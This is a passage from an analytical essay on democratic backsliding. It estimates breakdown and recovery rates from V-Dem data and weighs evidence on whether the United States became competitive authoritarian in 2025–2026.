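That figure combines two groups with different records. In 20 of the 44 countries, the decline closely followed a period of democratization. V-Dem calls these "Bell-turns", after the shape of the line on a graph. Fourteen of the 20 were democracies at some point, and 10 of those have broken down, about 70 percent. Nord and colleagues do not give the rate for countries that had been stable before their decline, but subtraction gives it:

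(15 − 10) / (28 − 14) = 5/14 = 36 percent

This assumes that the 14 Bell-turns were still democracies when they started to decline. V-Dem's list of regime types for 2025 is consistent with the result. Nine countries with a stable period before their decline are still democracies: Argentina, Greece, Italy, Peru, Senegal, Slovakia, Slovenia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The five that are no longer democracies include Hungary, Serbia, India and Mexico.

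For an established democracy, 36 percent is a better starting point than 54 percent. The 70 percent rate for Bell-turns includes countries such as Burkina Faso and Niger, where soldiers took power, and Libya, which had been an electoral democracy for about a year when civil war broke out. Leaving out these three, none of which fell to executive aggrandizement, lowers the overall rate from 54 percent to 48 percent (12 of 25).

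All these rates come from unfinished episodes, which can bias them in either direction. In some countries, democracy has had little time to break down, which makes the rates too low. Serbia and Mexico took about four years to go from the start of their decline to autocracy, and Hungary and India took about eight, but 8 of the 13 surviving democracies joined V-Dem's list only this year or last. Excluding those eight, democracy has broken down in 15 of the remaining 20 countries. Among the countries that had been stable beforehand, five of the nine survivors joined the list this year. Excluding those five, democracy has broken down in about half of the previously stable countries.

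The opposite bias arises because countries that recover leave the list. Suppose two more democracies begin to decline each year. One recovers after two years, and the other breaks down almost immediately and keeps getting worse for ten years. Half of all declines end in breakdown, but at any moment the list contains two countries of the first kind and ten of the second, so 83 percent of declines appear to end in breakdown.

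V-Dem's separate list of recovering countries gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Nine of them were democracies when their decline began, and four of those broke down before they started to recover. Adding the nine to the 28 gives 19 breakdowns among 37 democracies, or 51 percent, close to the 54 percent for the 28 alone. The combined figure still leaves out countries whose episodes have ended, whether well, as in South Korea, or badly, as in Türkiye.

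### Why estimates of survival differ so much

Counting only finished episodes avoids both biases but creates another, because it leaves out ongoing episodes that might end without breakdown. Of the 69 finished episodes that Sato and colleagues counted, 62 (90 percent) ended in breakdown. They excluded 12 that were still under way in 2021. If all 12 had ended without breakdown, the rate would be 77 percent. Other researchers have found much lower rates.

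| Count | Cases | Share that broke down |
|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues | 69 finished declines, 1900–2021 | 90% |
| Boese and colleagues | Declines in democracies, 1900–2019 | About 80% |
| Nord and colleagues | 28 unfinished declines, 2025 | 54% |
| Kaufman | 24 cases of backsliding up to 2024 | 50% |
| Brownlee and Miao | 30 declines, 2000–2019 | 27% |

The two highest rates come from the longest periods, which include the interwar dictatorships, the invasions of 1940 and the military coups of the 1960s and 1970s. In those cases democracy usually ended quickly and completely. The lower rates come from recent decades, when decline has been slower and has more often stopped partway. Brownlee and Miao's rate is also low because, as Mounk objected, it counts unfinished declines such as Hungary's as survivals.

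Kurt Weyland, a political scientist who has criticized the alarm over populism, examined about 40 populist governments in Latin America and Europe between 1985 and 2020 and found that democracy ended under fewer than a quarter of them. Weyland argues that populist leaders end democracy only where institutions are weak and an unusual opportunity arises, such as a severe crisis that they can resolve or a windfall from oil and gas. This rate is lower than V-Dem's, but the two aren't comparable, because Weyland includes every populist government, even those that did little damage to democracy, whereas V-Dem includes only countries where substantial damage has already occurred. Weyland's figure is more useful for estimating the risk when a populist first wins an election, but V-Dem's becomes more useful if the country's scores drop over the next few years.

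When an elected leader begins a serious decline in a previously stable democracy, a reasonable starting estimate for the chance of breakdown is between a third and a half. This estimate rests on few cases, and even fewer from rich countries. Most rich countries on V-Dem's list of declining democracies were added only recently. Greece has been on the list longer, and its decline seems to have paused.

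### Avoiding decline and surviving it

These rates may seem to contradict the finding that established democracies almost never fail. Vanessa Boese and colleagues offered a way to reconcile them in 2021, by treating democratic resilience as a process with two stages. A democracy can avoid decline altogether, and if it doesn't, it can still avoid breakdown. The two chances multiply:

chance of breakdown = chance that decline begins × chance that a decline ends in breakdown

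If, for example, 1 percent of a group of democracies begin to decline each year and 40 percent of declines end in breakdown, the group's hazard rate for breakdown is 0.4 percent a year. For a country already in decline, the relevant figure is the 40 percent chance of breakdown.

Boese and colleagues found that most democracies have been very good at avoiding decline, but only about one in five of those that began to decline survived as democracies. Strong judicial constraints on the executive were associated with both avoiding decline and surviving it. Higher income was associated only with avoiding it.

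If that is right, wealth protects a democracy mainly by keeping a serious decline from starting, and the low base rates for rich countries are much less reassuring once one has started. But so few rich democracies have gone through a serious decline that wealth could also help them survive one without the effect showing up in the data. Treisman's model would not settle the matter either, because it combines the risk that a decline starts with the risk that democracy does not survive it.

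Among countries already in decline, luck also seems to matter. *Democracy in Trouble* compares democracies that survived an elected leader's attack with similar ones that did not. Leaders in both groups used much the same tactics, often targeting the media, civil society and the courts. Where democracy survived, the leader had made a serious mistake, such as a major policy failure, and lost office because of it. The leaders who succeeded mostly avoided such mistakes or limited the damage, often by appealing to ethnic or national identity. If a democracy survived because of its leader's mistake, that is weak evidence that its institutions would hold against a more careful leader.

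### How often democracies recover

Democracy can recover after a breakdown. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) examines U-turns, in which recovery soon follows a decline. The final version, published in 2025, counts 102 U-turns among 198 episodes of autocratization between 1900 and 2023, or 52 percent. In the *Democracy Report*, Nord and colleagues put the rate at roughly 70 percent for the current wave of autocratization.

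Both figures include countries that were never democracies. Among declines that began in democracies, the V-Dem Institute reports that democracy broke down and then recovered in 46 percent. Another 11 percent stopped before breakdown, according to Capacity4dev's *U-turns*, a summary of the same research on a European Commission website. Together, democracy was rescued or restored in 57 percent of these declines. Most of these recoveries began within about five years of the decline's start.

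Elections were often the turning point, and Nord and colleagues find that the first one after the decline begins is often decisive. Each further term gives the leader more time to replace judges and election officials. Orbán's defeat in Hungary after four consecutive terms is unusual. Chong and Gradstein, in *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery*, suggest that polarized and unstable democracies create a demand for strong central authority, but that concentrated power then provokes a backlash, which may explain why so many declines reverse. They also find that polarization tends to rise before a democracy collapses and to fall after democracy returns.

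*The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) argues that U-turns are poor evidence of resilience. The label describes how a country's score changes, so it can apply to a country that ends up an autocracy. Of the 68 U-turns between 1900 and 2022 that returned a country to roughly its earlier level, 36 began and ended with the country an autocracy. The category also groups very different events, such as the liberation of the Netherlands from German occupation and South Korea's recovery from the period between 2008 and 2017, when its presidents overstepped their powers.

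Their main objection is that recent recoveries do not last. They looked at countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back, and counted a recovery as lasting if the EDI did not fall by more than 0.05 within five years. By their figures, about four in five recoveries before 1994 passed this test. Of the 21 since then, five were too recent to judge and only two of the other 16 passed, Malawi and Mali, which both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

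The test is strict, however. A fall of 0.05, half the ERT threshold, counts as failure, so a country that slipped from 0.62 to 0.56 would fail while remaining a democracy. The five years begin only when a country's scores stop improving, which leaves out recoveries still in progress. The count also excludes countries that halted a decline before breakdown, as Poland and Brazil did, although Bianchi and colleagues discuss both as examples of fragile recoveries. Their evidence shows that a democracy that has broken down and returned is likely to slip again, but not that most such countries go back to being autocracies within five years.

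A country can recover its democracy even after an earlier recovery has failed. Bianchi and colleagues describe how Sri Lanka's voters removed an increasingly authoritarian president, Mahinda Rajapaksa, in 2015, and how his successor tried to make him prime minister in 2018. Rajapaksa's brother won the presidency the following year. Mass protests drove the brother from office in 2022, and Nord and colleagues report that Sri Lanka's democracy score in 2025 was the highest in its history.

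### Four recoveries

Bianchi and colleagues give three reasons why recoveries falter. Loyalists of the old government keep their posts, the new government finds its inherited powers useful, and foreign governments put less pressure on leaders to give those powers up. Poland, Brazil, South Korea and Zambia have had these problems to very different degrees. V-Dem's scores for these countries cover the period through the end of 2025, so they don't reflect the 2026 elections in Brazil and Zambia.

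Poland has had the most trouble with the old government's loyalists. The Law and Justice party took over public broadcasting and filled the Constitutional Tribunal with its allies after 2015, then lost power to Donald Tusk's coalition in 2023. Poland's LDI has since risen by 0.228 but is still below its 2015 level. The Tribunal and President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, obstructed Tusk's reforms. Karol Nawrocki, whom the party backed, won the presidency in June 2025, so Tusk's opponents kept the veto. Unlike Magyar in Hungary, Tusk lacks the majority to get around it. He could break the rules to remove the old government's appointees faster, but that would weaken the rule of law he is trying to restore.

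Brazil's courts have been able to act more forcefully. They barred Jair Bolsonaro from running for office and later convicted him of attempting a coup after his defeat in 2022. The LDI has risen by 0.164 since that election. But many Brazilians still believe Bolsonaro's false claim that the vote was rigged, and Bianchi and colleagues think the attempt to prosecute senior officers has worsened relations with the military.

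South Korea ended its crisis fastest. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, parliament voted it down within hours, and Yoon lost office the following year. V-Dem listed the country as autocratizing in last year's report but now classes it as a liberal democracy, close to qualifying for a second U-turn. His declaration looks like the kind of blunder that *Democracy in Trouble* describes, and a leader who had moved gradually might have been harder to stop.

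In Zambia, the new government has itself undermined democracy. Hakainde Hichilema, whom the previous government had jailed, won the presidency in 2021 and decriminalized criticism of the president. Zambia was a democracy again by 2022. His government then obstructed opposition parties and introduced an intrusive cybercrime law, and by 2025 V-Dem again classed the country as an electoral autocracy, though in the grey zone. Zambia is still on V-Dem's list of successful U-turns because, under the ERT rule, a new breakdown counts only after a country has held a national election as an autocracy.

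## The case that the United States is becoming a competitive authoritarian regime

The United States is the richest country on V-Dem's list of democracies in decline, and nearly all of its decline came in a single year. V-Dem still classifies it as an electoral democracy, but Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who introduced the concept of competitive authoritarianism, think it has already become a competitive authoritarian regime.

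### Raising the cost of opposition

Levitsky and Way made their argument in *The Path to American Authoritarianism*, a February 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They were concerned about what a government can do to its opponents between elections. They did not predict a dictatorship, since they expected the Constitution to stay in force and elections to go ahead in 2028, and they thought the Republicans could lose.

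In their account, a president begins by putting loyalists in charge of the Justice Department, the tax service and the regulatory agencies. These bodies already have wide discretion over whom to investigate, audit, fund or license, so a loyal official can turn them against critics without any new law. The Justice Department can open a criminal investigation of a rival, the tax service can audit a donor, and a regulator can hold up a media company's merger. The same officials can protect the president's allies by leaving them alone.

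These measures can work even when they fail in court. The target has to pay lawyers and may lose customers long before a judge rules, and others who see this become more cautious. A donor who fears an audit gives less, a newspaper owner with government contracts softens the coverage, and a promising politician decides not to run. The opposition remains legal, but it goes into the next election with less money, less favourable coverage and weaker candidates.

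Several events of 2025 fit this description. The Justice Department prosecuted two of Trump's old adversaries, the former FBI director James Comey and New York's attorney general, Letitia James. A judge dismissed both cases in November because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful. The administration withheld federal money from universities, and several settled to get it back. Trump also threatened to take away Harvard's tax exemption.

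The clearest example is Trump's series of executive orders against law firms that had represented his opponents. Nord and colleagues report that when firms challenged the orders in court, four federal judges ruled that the orders violated the firms' constitutional rights. By then, the threat had led nine other large firms to make deals with the White House, promising free legal work worth more than $900 million.

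In an interview with Foreign Affairs about the essay, Levitsky and Way also argued that the president's own party has not stopped this because Republican politicians won't break with Trump while he is more popular with Republican voters than they are. They added that Americans have never lived under this kind of government and tend to assume it can't happen to them.

The February essay was mostly a forecast. By December, Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt (2025) had concluded in *The Price of American Authoritarianism* that the United States "has descended into competitive authoritarianism". Daniel Ziblatt, their new co-author, had written *How Democracies Die* with Levitsky. The three consider the change reversible, and the Harvard Kennedy School says they argue that the country has entered a "phase" of competitive authoritarianism.

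### Where a flawed democracy ends

Every democracy has some abuse of power, so the argument depends on how Levitsky and Way distinguish a flawed democracy from a competitive authoritarian regime. Their 2002 paper *Elections Without Democracy* lists four things a democracy needs: free and fair elections, voting rights for nearly all adults, broad protection of civil liberties (including the freedom to criticize the government without reprisal), and elected officials who really govern. A flawed democracy sometimes violates these conditions, but a competitive authoritarian regime violates them often and seriously enough to give the government an unfair advantage over the opposition.

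In a *New York Times* essay in May 2025, Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt proposed the simpler test of whether people are punished for peacefully opposing the government. By this test, a country is no longer a full democracy if critics have to think twice because they could plausibly face an investigation or lose their funding.

This standard is stricter than RoW's, which requires reasonably free and fair multiparty elections and an EDI above 0.5. The American EDI for 2025 is 0.74. A government that counts votes honestly but regularly punishes its critics could fail Levitsky and Way's test and comfortably pass V-Dem's. So part of the disagreement over the United States is about what to call facts that both sides accept.

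The stricter standard is imprecise because Levitsky and Way do not specify how many reprisals make a pattern, so two careful people could count the same cases and reach different verdicts. An opposition victory wouldn't show that the standard is unmet, since they expect oppositions to win sometimes under competitive authoritarianism. Better evidence would be whether donors, candidates, lawyers and editors have backed away from opposing the government. The law firms' settlements suggest that some have, but nobody has yet measured how common this is across the country.

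In *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* (2020), Levitsky and Way observed that competitive authoritarian regimes had begun to appear in countries with strong democratic institutions, and warned that they could spread to the West. Most of the regimes they had studied earlier grew out of collapsing dictatorships, where courts and parties were weak from the start.

### V-Dem's scores

V-Dem's data provide a more systematic test. The American LDI was 0.79 in 2023, 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025. The 24 percent drop in 2025 was the country's largest in any year since 1789, and it moved the United States from 20th to 51st place among 179 countries. Over the four years of Trump's first term, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.73, and it had only partly recovered by 2023.

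The LDI was last this low in 1965, the year of the Voting Rights Act, but Nord and colleagues stress that the problems then were very different. American democracy scored poorly in the early 1960s mainly because Southern states kept Black citizens from voting, whereas the 2025 score reflects few checks on the president and pressure on critics.

| Component | Earlier score | 2025 | How unusual the 2025 level is |
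|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 | Lowest in over 100 years |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | 0.90 (2024) | 0.84 | Lowest since 1900 |
| Equality before the law and individual liberty | 0.94 (2023) | 0.82 | Back to the late 1960s |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 (2023) | 0.73 | Lowest since the end of the Second World War |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 (2024) | 0.91 | Small change |
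| Clean elections, suffrage, elected officials | – | – | No change in 2025 |

**Congress.** Legislative constraints fell by 29 percent in a year. On V-Dem's 0 to 4 scale, the score for whether the legislature or other bodies would question illegal conduct by the executive dropped from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025. The score for whether the legislature investigates in practice dropped from 3.7 to 2.3. As evidence, Nord and colleagues say that the administration cancelled or redirected money Congress had approved, despite a 1974 law against doing so. They also cite the Senate's confirmation of unqualified loyalists and the firing of inspectors general, the internal watchdogs, at at least 17 agencies.

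Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, more than in all of his first term. Congress passed 49 laws. Nord and colleagues describe nearly all of them as minor, although one was a very large tax and spending act.

Some of this decline would probably have happened under any president. In 2023 a Republican House was investigating a Democratic president, and in 2025 Republicans controlled both Congress and the White House. Legislators usually scrutinize a president of their own party less. But one party has controlled both branches many times in the past century, and V-Dem's score was never this low, so party control can explain only part of the fall. Scores from a period of divided government would show how much it explains.

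The score for judicial constraints fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84. V-Dem's experts lowered their scores for the government's compliance with court rulings and for the Supreme Court's independence. Nord and colleagues cite court orders that the administration refused to follow, and misconduct complaints and impeachment resolutions against judges who ruled against it. On his first day back in office, Trump also pardoned about 1,500 people convicted over the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol.

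The smaller fall makes sense because the judiciary still works, even if the president sometimes ignores its rulings. Opponents have brought more than 600 lawsuits against the administration, and judges have blocked many of its policies.

The score for equality before the law and individual liberty fell from 0.94 to 0.82. Nord and colleagues cite deportations without due process and at least 32 deaths in immigration custody in 2025. They also cite changes at the Justice Department's civil rights division, where about 70 percent of the lawyers left after its priorities shifted. Some of their other examples, such as immigration officers fatally shooting two people in Minnesota, happened in 2026 and can't have affected the scores for 2025.

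All of V-Dem's measures of free expression declined substantially. The White House took over choosing which reporters cover the president up close, and the Defense Department told journalists to publish only information it had authorized. Trump sued *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times*. Pressure on universities lowered the score for academic freedom.

The decline in this component began in 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. Nord and colleagues suggest that the likely reasons include Trump's campaign threats against broadcasters and the decision by Jeff Bezos, the owner of *The Washington Post*, to block its endorsement of Kamala Harris. An owner's fear of a future president could well be an early case of what Levitsky and Way describe. But that part of the decline is weaker evidence about how the American state behaves, because it was not an act of government censorship.

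### What produced the fall

The LDI fell by 0.18 in 2025. By a rough estimate from the published scores, the fall in the EDI and the drop in civil liberties and checks on the executive each account for about half of that. The EDI fell from 0.84 to 0.74, which under V-Dem's formula would alone have lowered the LDI by a little under 0.10. The drop in civil liberties and checks on the executive would alone have had about the same effect.

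Nearly all of the EDI's decline came from a fall in freedom of expression, since freedom of association moved only slightly and the other three components did not change. Freedom of expression therefore accounts for around two-fifths of the year's fall in the LDI, and the weakening of Congress for a little over a quarter. The four principal investigators who comment on the *Democracy Report* also attribute most of the fall to media freedom and Congress.

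This breakdown matters because critics such as Little and Meng suspect that experts have become stricter, and ratings of free expression are harder to check than most. But after more than a decade, the worldwide gap between V-Dem's scores and those predicted from countable facts was about 0.05, and the American EDI fell by twice that in a year. Experts would have had to change their standards very suddenly, and for the United States in particular, to produce that fall.

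The same four researchers think the *Democracy Report* overstates the global decline, noting that LDI scores for 175 of 179 countries did not change significantly in 2025. But they still call the American decline "the big story" of the year, which is another reason to take it seriously.

Weaker constraints from Congress affected the country's category more than its score. A liberal democracy needs a liberal component above 0.8. The American figure, an average of three indices, is now about 0.76. If the index for legislative constraints had stayed at 0.86, the average would have been 0.84, above the cutoff. The country might still have lost its liberal democracy rating, because its scores for access to justice and predictable enforcement of the law also fell, and each has its own cutoff.

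### A fall as fast as a coup

Levitsky and Way's theory describes a gradual process, and V-Dem's data usually show one, but the American decline was much faster. Staffan Lindberg, quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026), estimates that Trump did in one year what took Viktor Orbán about four years in Hungary, Aleksandar Vučić eight in Serbia, and Erdoğan in Turkey and Narendra Modi in India about ten.

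Declines this fast usually involve military force. *Democratic Backsliding Reaches Western Democracies, with U.S. Decline "Unprecedented"*, a blog post, reports that only six countries have had a larger one-year drop in the LDI since 2000, and that five of those drops involved military coups. Marina Nord told Abramsky (2026), in *The Rapid and "Unprecedented" Collapse of American Democracy*, that V-Dem's researchers had found only 35 cases since 1789 in which a democracy deteriorated so quickly. Most involved coups or invasions, but Germany in 1933 was one of the exceptions.

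El Salvador may be the closest recent parallel under an elected leader. Nord and colleagues compare the speed of its decline between 2019 and 2021, under President Nayib Bukele, to that of a coup. El Salvador is now an electoral autocracy. But it was a much poorer and younger democracy than the United States, and Bukele's party had enough votes in the legislature to replace the country's top judges, whereas Trump has no such power over the Supreme Court.

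A fast decline is not necessarily deep or lasting. Hungary's total loss on the LDI is about twice that of the United States, and Orbán wrote his changes into the constitution. Trump has relied largely on executive orders, which any president can issue or revoke in a day. That helps explain the speed of the decline and should make much of the damage easier for a successor to undo.

Other changes will be harder to reverse. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can't stop the president from firing the heads of independent agencies, ending a precedent from 1935. Every future president will have that power. The ruling matters to Levitsky and Way's argument because independent agencies regulate broadcasting and review mergers, and a commissioner whom the president can fire has less reason to resist pressure to punish a critic.

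The speed also makes the historical odds harder to apply. The starting estimate of a one-third to one-half chance of breakdown comes mostly from slower declines in poorer countries. A fast start could mean that the leader is unusually determined, or it could alarm voters and judges early enough for them to respond. There are too few comparable cases to tell which matters more.

### What other raters found

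Since 2017, the monitoring group Bright Line Watch has asked political scientists at American universities to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. According to its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), the average rating was 67 in November 2024, 55 in February 2025 and 53 in April 2025, the lowest on record. It stayed close to 53 through the summer and then began to rise. In July 2026, 568 political scientists gave an average rating of 60, about the same as the lowest point of Trump's first term.

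Twelve points of the fall came by February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office and before most of the events that V-Dem cites. Ratings then recovered somewhat while those events continued. The respondents may have reacted to the early purges and executive orders, but they were probably also rating what they expected to happen, and raised their scores when it turned out less badly than they had feared.

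Comparisons with other countries raise a similar doubt. The same experts recently gave the United States and Mexico 60, Poland 63, the United Kingdom 83 and Canada 88. V-Dem rates the United States well above Mexico, with EDI scores of 0.74 and 0.47. American political scientists may be harsher about their own country, which they know in more detail, or more lenient about Mexico.

The Century Foundation, a progressive American think tank, found a larger drop. *Century’s New Democracy Meter Shows America Took an Authoritarian Turn in 2025* describes a new 100-point scale divided among 23 questions. The United States scored 79 for 2024 and 57 for 2025.

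| Category | Maximum | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State institutions | 30 | 22 | 10 |
| Media, civil society, business and universities | 30 | 26 | 20 |
| Rights | 25 | 19 | 15 |
| Elections | 15 | 12 | 12 |

More than half of the loss was in state institutions. The executive branch's score alone fell from 9 to 3 out of 10, according to The Century Foundation's *United States Democracy Meter 2025 Scoring* (2026). One reason was that the administration shrank or dismantled federal agencies without authorization from Congress.

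The score depends a good deal on how the categories are weighted. Elections count for only 15 points, and they were the one category that did not decline. If elections made up half of the total, the score would have fallen from 79 to about 66. Either weighting is defensible, since fair elections are the main way to remove a bad government, but a government can also do great harm between elections.

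The method is also less rigorous than V-Dem's. The main author, Nate Schenkkan, designed the questions and did the scoring, which colleagues at the foundation reviewed. They scored 2024 in late 2025, already knowing what had followed. They say they tried to keep that knowledge out of the 2024 score, but hindsight could have raised or lowered it. The meter is most useful as a detailed, reasoned account of one year, and it adds little independent evidence about the exact size of the drop.

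A 2025 study by McKenzie Carrier and Thomas Carothers of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, compared the American decline with declines elsewhere. Nord and colleagues cite it in support of their finding that the American decline has been exceptionally fast. Carothers (2026) argues in *The Effects of U.S. Democratic Backsliding on U.S. Power*, published in July, that the erosion is weakening four key elements of American power, probably for a long time.

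Law professors surveyed by Bright Line Watch and UCLA Law in February and March 2026 reported a significant erosion of the rule of law, including politicized law enforcement and executive overreach. Brendan Nyhan, who co-directs Bright Line Watch, said that experts across the political spectrum saw important threats.

These sources agree on the direction, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent. Most of the raters are American academics or policy researchers, who read the same news and know one another's work. V-Dem's experts on the United States probably come from the same circles. Freedom House, which uses its own analysts, lowered the American score for 2025 by only three points.

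### Weak checks or unfair elections

Strong evidence shows that checks on the president have weakened. Levitsky and Way's label also requires that the abuses make political competition unfair. Bright Line Watch asked about this difference in its July 2026 survey, in which political scientists and the public chose which of four descriptions best fits the United States.

| Description | Experts, now | Public, now | Average probability experts give it for 2032 |
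|---|---|---|---|
| Free and fair elections, strong checks | 3% | 16% | 24% |
| Free and fair elections, moderate checks | 55% | 36% | 41% |
| Unfair, tilted elections, weak checks | 41% | 34% | 27% |
| Leaders cannot be voted out, no real checks | 1% | 14% | 8% |

The third description is close to competitive authoritarianism. About two in five political scientists think it fits, so Levitsky and Way's view is common in their field, but a majority prefer a milder description. Almost none of the experts think checks are still strong. Among the public, the same share of Republicans and Democrats, 32 percent, choose the third description. They may blame different people, since only 25 percent of Republicans think elections are free of pervasive fraud or manipulation, which Trump has repeatedly alleged without evidence.

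Bright Line Watch also tracks specific events, which gives a better idea of whether the government is punishing opponents. In December 2025 it launched a set of forecasting questions on Metaculus, a prediction website, about possible threats to democracy in 2025 and 2026. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events still being tracked had happened. Several closely match the methods that Levitsky and Way describe:

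- The White House directed federal agencies to target at least three prominent critics of the president.
- The government opened formal investigations of at least five leading universities.
- Senior Justice Department officials overrode normal procedures to pursue an opponent of the president.
- They also overrode normal procedures to protect the president, his family or his allies.
- A cabinet department gave a company a contract worth over $100 million, without competition, after the company had donated $1 million to a group linked to Trump.

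These questions have written criteria, so the answers depend less on the rater's mood than a rating from 0 to 100 does. But the total of 11 is a poor measure of authoritarianism, because it includes attacks on judges or legislators by private individuals and a former vice admiral's decision to run for Congress soon after leaving the navy. Nobody has applied the same questions to earlier presidents, so the list can't show how much of what it records is new. The Trump Action Tracker, which Nord and colleagues cite for its 2,651 entries, has the same limitation and counts statements as well as actions.

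The events show that the government has repeatedly used its powers against opponents, but not how much this has hurt the opposition's ability to compete. Showing that would require evidence, for example, that Democratic candidates raised less money than they otherwise would have or that newspapers dropped stories. On present evidence, the United States fits the part of Levitsky and Way's definition about reprisals much better than the part about an unfair advantage at elections.

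The experts' forecasts imply a 35 percent chance that the country will fit one of the two worst descriptions in 2032, while Treisman's estimate of 1 in 1,400 a year implies less than half a percent over six years. The two numbers refer to different events, because Treisman estimated the chance of a fall below V-Dem's lower threshold, and many of the experts think the country already has unfair elections. The experts also know who is in power and what the government has done, which Treisman's model leaves out. However, Bright Line Watch has found that experts tend to overestimate the chance of bad events, so 35 percent is probably too high.

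The experts also think a great deal depends on the 2028 presidential election. They expect American democracy to rate 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins, and 49 if a Republican with his endorsement wins. A rating of 49 would be the lowest since the surveys began.

That range fits a forecast Levitsky and Way made before Trump returned to office. Political Wire's *America's Coming Age of Instability* (2023) quotes them predicting that the United States would probably move back and forth between dysfunctional democracy and competitive authoritarian rule. If they are right, the country's classification in any one year will depend heavily on who won the last presidential election and will be a poor guide to how the country is governed ten years later.

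## The case that the United States is still a democracy

V-Dem and Freedom House still class the United States as a democracy, and in November 2026 the opposition won both houses of Congress. People who think Levitsky and Way are wrong about the country give several reasons. Some scholars accept that Trump has done serious damage but deny that the regime type has changed. Some expect federalism, the courts, the country's wealth and its evenly divided voters to limit what any president can do. Supporters of a strong presidency defend many of the disputed acts as lawful, and some critics think the experts who rate American democracy are too left-wing to judge Trump fairly.

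### Why Freedom House's score fell so little

Freedom House gives the United States 81 out of 100 for 2025 and still rates it Free. The score is the country's lowest since Freedom House began publishing scores out of 100 in 2002. It fell by 3 points in a year, a drop that only Bulgaria matched among Free countries, and by 12 over two decades, under presidents of both parties. But the country lost nine of those 12 points before Trump's second term, which looks more like a long decline than a sudden change of regime.

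The latest Freedom House score is less than 4 percent below the previous year's, while V-Dem's LDI fell by 24 percent. The Freedom House score fell because the United States lost a point on each of three questions. On whether elected officials determine policy, Freedom House cites gridlock in Congress, a 43-day government shutdown and Trump's claims to powers that belong to Congress. On corruption, it cites the Trump family's business ventures and cuts that left the Justice Department unit that investigates political corruption with two career lawyers, down from 36. On freedom of personal expression, it cites several years of rising threats and the administration's attempts to punish non-citizens for nonviolent speech.

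Freedom House kept its scores for media freedom, academic freedom, judicial independence and due process at 3 out of 4, although it describes government pressure in all four areas. Because it scores in whole points, its ratings can miss a decline that V-Dem's finer scale would show. For example, if the true level of media freedom fell from 3.4 to 2.6, the rounded score would be 3 in both years.

The two surveys also give different weight to limits on presidential power. Congress's weakness affects mainly one of Freedom House's 25 questions, but an index of legislative constraints makes up a third of V-Dem's liberal component. Many of Freedom House's other questions, such as those on property rights and religious worship, have little to do with presidential power.

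V-Dem's formula also magnifies declines that affect several components at once. The LDI fell by 0.22 between 2023 and 2025, but a plain average of its eight components would have fallen by about 0.08, by a rough calculation from the published scores. The formula therefore accounts for much of the 24 percent figure, and the gap between the surveys comes largely from how they calculate their scores. Freedom House describes many of the same events as V-Dem, so its small drop is weak evidence that those events were minor.

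Another feature of V-Dem's method limited how far the American score could fall in 2025. Nord and colleagues explain that experts reassess elections only in election years, so the 2025 score relies on the 2024 vote, which was free and fair. This is one reason they called the 2026 midterms decisive.

A bad election would have to lower the United States' score on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) a long way to end its status as an electoral democracy. The country's EDI is 0.74, and the cutoff is 0.5. Assuming full marks for suffrage and elected officials, and no change in anything else, its score for clean elections would have to drop from about 0.90 to 0.37 to bring the EDI down to the cutoff. The country could lose its status sooner if experts' rating of whether its elections are free and fair fell to 2 or below on a scale of 0 to 4.

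### Serious damage but the same regime

McFaul (2026), a Stanford political scientist and former ambassador to Russia, argues in *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break* that Trump's re-election led to one of the biggest assaults on democratic institutions in American history, but that the assault failed. Writing the day after the midterms, he expects any further attempts to fail too, now that Democrats will control Congress.

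In an ECPS interview, *Prof. Frances E. Lee* (2026), the Princeton political scientist argues that the Trump administration has not gained the ability to manipulate electoral competition, because states run elections and the courts are independent. She accepts that Trump has authoritarian ambitions and that his use of emergency and tariff powers has exposed weaknesses in the Constitution.

Lee and McFaul's disagreement with Levitsky and Way is partly about which test to use. Levitsky and Way ask whether people suffer consequences for opposing the government, while Lee and McFaul put more weight on whether the opposition can still win and take office. Freedom House's scores for 2025 support Lee and McFaul on that point, giving the United States full marks for the election of the president and of Congress, the freedom to form parties, and the opposition's chance of gaining power.

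The two tests overlap when the government targets the opposition's resources. In April 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to investigate ActBlue, the Democrats' main fundraising platform, while the equivalent Republican platform did not face the same scrutiny. Freedom House found no major developments in the investigation by the end of the year. If the investigation had shut ActBlue down before an election, Lee and McFaul's case would have been much harder to make.

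### Federalism and divided voters

Orbán could rewrite Hungary's constitution because he controlled two-thirds of its parliament. Amending the US Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Republicans held the House by only 218 to 213 at the end of 2025, and Democrats held 24 of the 50 governorships. With voters so evenly split, no party is close to the majorities Fidesz had.

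State governments also hold powers that a would-be autocrat would want, above all the power to run elections. In March 2025 Trump issued an executive order requiring voters to prove their citizenship and putting vote counting under federal oversight. A federal court permanently blocked it in October, and the administration appealed. Trump also sent National Guard troops to Los Angeles without the consent of California's governor and planned similar deployments in Chicago and Portland. He gave up in December after several court defeats. Deployments continued in Memphis and New Orleans, where the governors had agreed to them, so state power offers less protection in states that the president's allies govern.

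Voters' ability to remove members of Congress also seems to have lasted. King, Ebanks and Katz (2024), in *How American Politics Ensures Electoral Accountability in Congress*, estimate that an incumbent's chance of losing is high on average and shows no trend over time. They are sceptical of using polarization to judge the health of a democracy, since critics in the 1950s thought the parties were too alike and critics now think they are too far apart. Their work describes the system before Trump's second term.

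Other research suggests that American democracy will survive. Treisman estimates that the risk of breakdown is low, largely because the country is wealthy, and Weyland finds that populists end democracy only where institutions are weak.

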